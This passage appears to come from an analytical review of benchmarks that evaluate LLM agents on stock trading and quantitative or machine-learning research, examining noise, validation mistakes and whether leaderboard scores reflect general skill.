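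Removing an input tests whether the agents used it profitably. The five models that traded frequently all tended to buy the stocks with the best news. Yet when Wang hid the headlines from two of them, their returns changed by only −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. *LiveTradeBench* instead delayed the agents' decisions. On US stocks, positions two days out of date earned slightly more than the agents' actual positions, which suggests that their daily adjustments there added very little.

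Wang's agents were mid-size models that answered one prompt per decision, without tools or long memory. They did not build features or run backtests, so the finding that they lacked alpha does not apply to research agents. Most factor pools in *Report2Alpha-Bench* passed after the scorer had removed market and style returns, so those agents did find returns that came from something other than market and style exposure.

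*Quant-Arena* is harder to interpret because its score also depends on how much of the account was invested. It would help to run a few hundred random rankings through the same evaluator for comparison. Because the accounts held so much cash, random rankings might also have fallen well short of the market, and a loss of 5% might be better than the average random ranking.

### Whether the scores measure machine-learning skill

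Skill at validation transfers to other work most clearly of the abilities these tests require. An agent that sets aside random days for validation when neighbouring days share their returns would probably make the same mistake with repeated measurements of one patient or one machine. Skill at validation is also easier to measure than profit. In the Everesteer study, using random validation days inflated the agents' estimates by far more than the difference between the models' scores. A few runs are therefore enough to reveal the mistake, and it doesn't depend on which market years the test covers.

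Skill at designing experiments should transfer too. The controls that helped GPT-6.1 Sol abandon a report's explanation are ordinary scientific practice. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen and colleagues apply similar discipline to Kaggle competitions with a system that first lists what is likely to limit performance, then tests one change at a time. Its first complete solutions won medals in 57.6% of attempts on 22 competitions, compared with 12.1% for a version with the same models and tools that went straight to coding. A version that searched for methods first, without diagnosing the problem, reached 28.8%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the diagnosis, at least in a field where a good validation score usually predicts a good score on unseen data.

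Restraint, meaning the willingness to report that nothing worked, matters wherever data are noisy, and simulated data can measure it without any market luck.

The score also depends on factors that have little to do with machine learning. To score well, an agent needs to know how share splits affect prices, when each kind of data becomes public, and which effects other investors already exploit. It also needs a test year that suits its strategy, as 2024 suited GPT-6 Astra's cash rule.

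The Everesteer standalone experiments come closest to testing machine learning alone, because the agents get anonymous columns and only have to predict. On most prompts, the choice of model also explained the least variation in scores in these experiments. Gaps between models are larger where agents must also invent hypotheses, react to feedback or keep working to a deadline. Those are real abilities, but a leaderboard score combines them with market knowledge and luck.

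Comparisons with other benchmarks have so far revealed little about whether generally abler models trade better. *LiveTradeBench* compared 21 models' trading returns with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for US stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket, where people bet on events. These figures do not rule out a link, because the trading results were so noisy that they would show almost no correlation even if general ability mattered a great deal. With 21 models, a correlation near zero has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.4. The best Sharpe ratio on stocks was 2.64 over 50 days, a t-statistic of only about 1.2. If the agents' daily returns had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, chance alone would produce as wide a spread of Sharpe ratios as the one observed.

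A comparison with machine-learning work would be more relevant. Chen and colleagues list published results from PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models for tasks such as mathematics and coding. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2 and Kimi K3 32.0. Kimi finished ahead on Everesteer's platform, partly because so many Sol agents never staked anything, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

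Machine-learning benchmarks also have measurement problems. *Pro² Agent* won four more medals with 48 hours than with 24, but each time limit was run only once, so the difference could be luck. Medals are also a coarse measure, because they show only which cutoffs a score passed. *MLE-World* (2026), which tests ways of predicting the outcome of machine-learning experiments, describes a competition where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission with 0.99996 gets no medal. The paper also compares two search methods. One won twice as many gold medals, but the other beat more human entries on average. The pass mark in *Report2Alpha-Bench* has the same problem.

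Zhang and colleagues conjecture that models that do well at quantitative research may also be more reliable in other decisions with noisy data and many interacting causes, but say they have not tested this. To do so, evaluators would have to run the same models several times each on both kinds of task, using the same harness. With only the nine models in *Quant-Arena*, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could reliably detect only a strong relationship.
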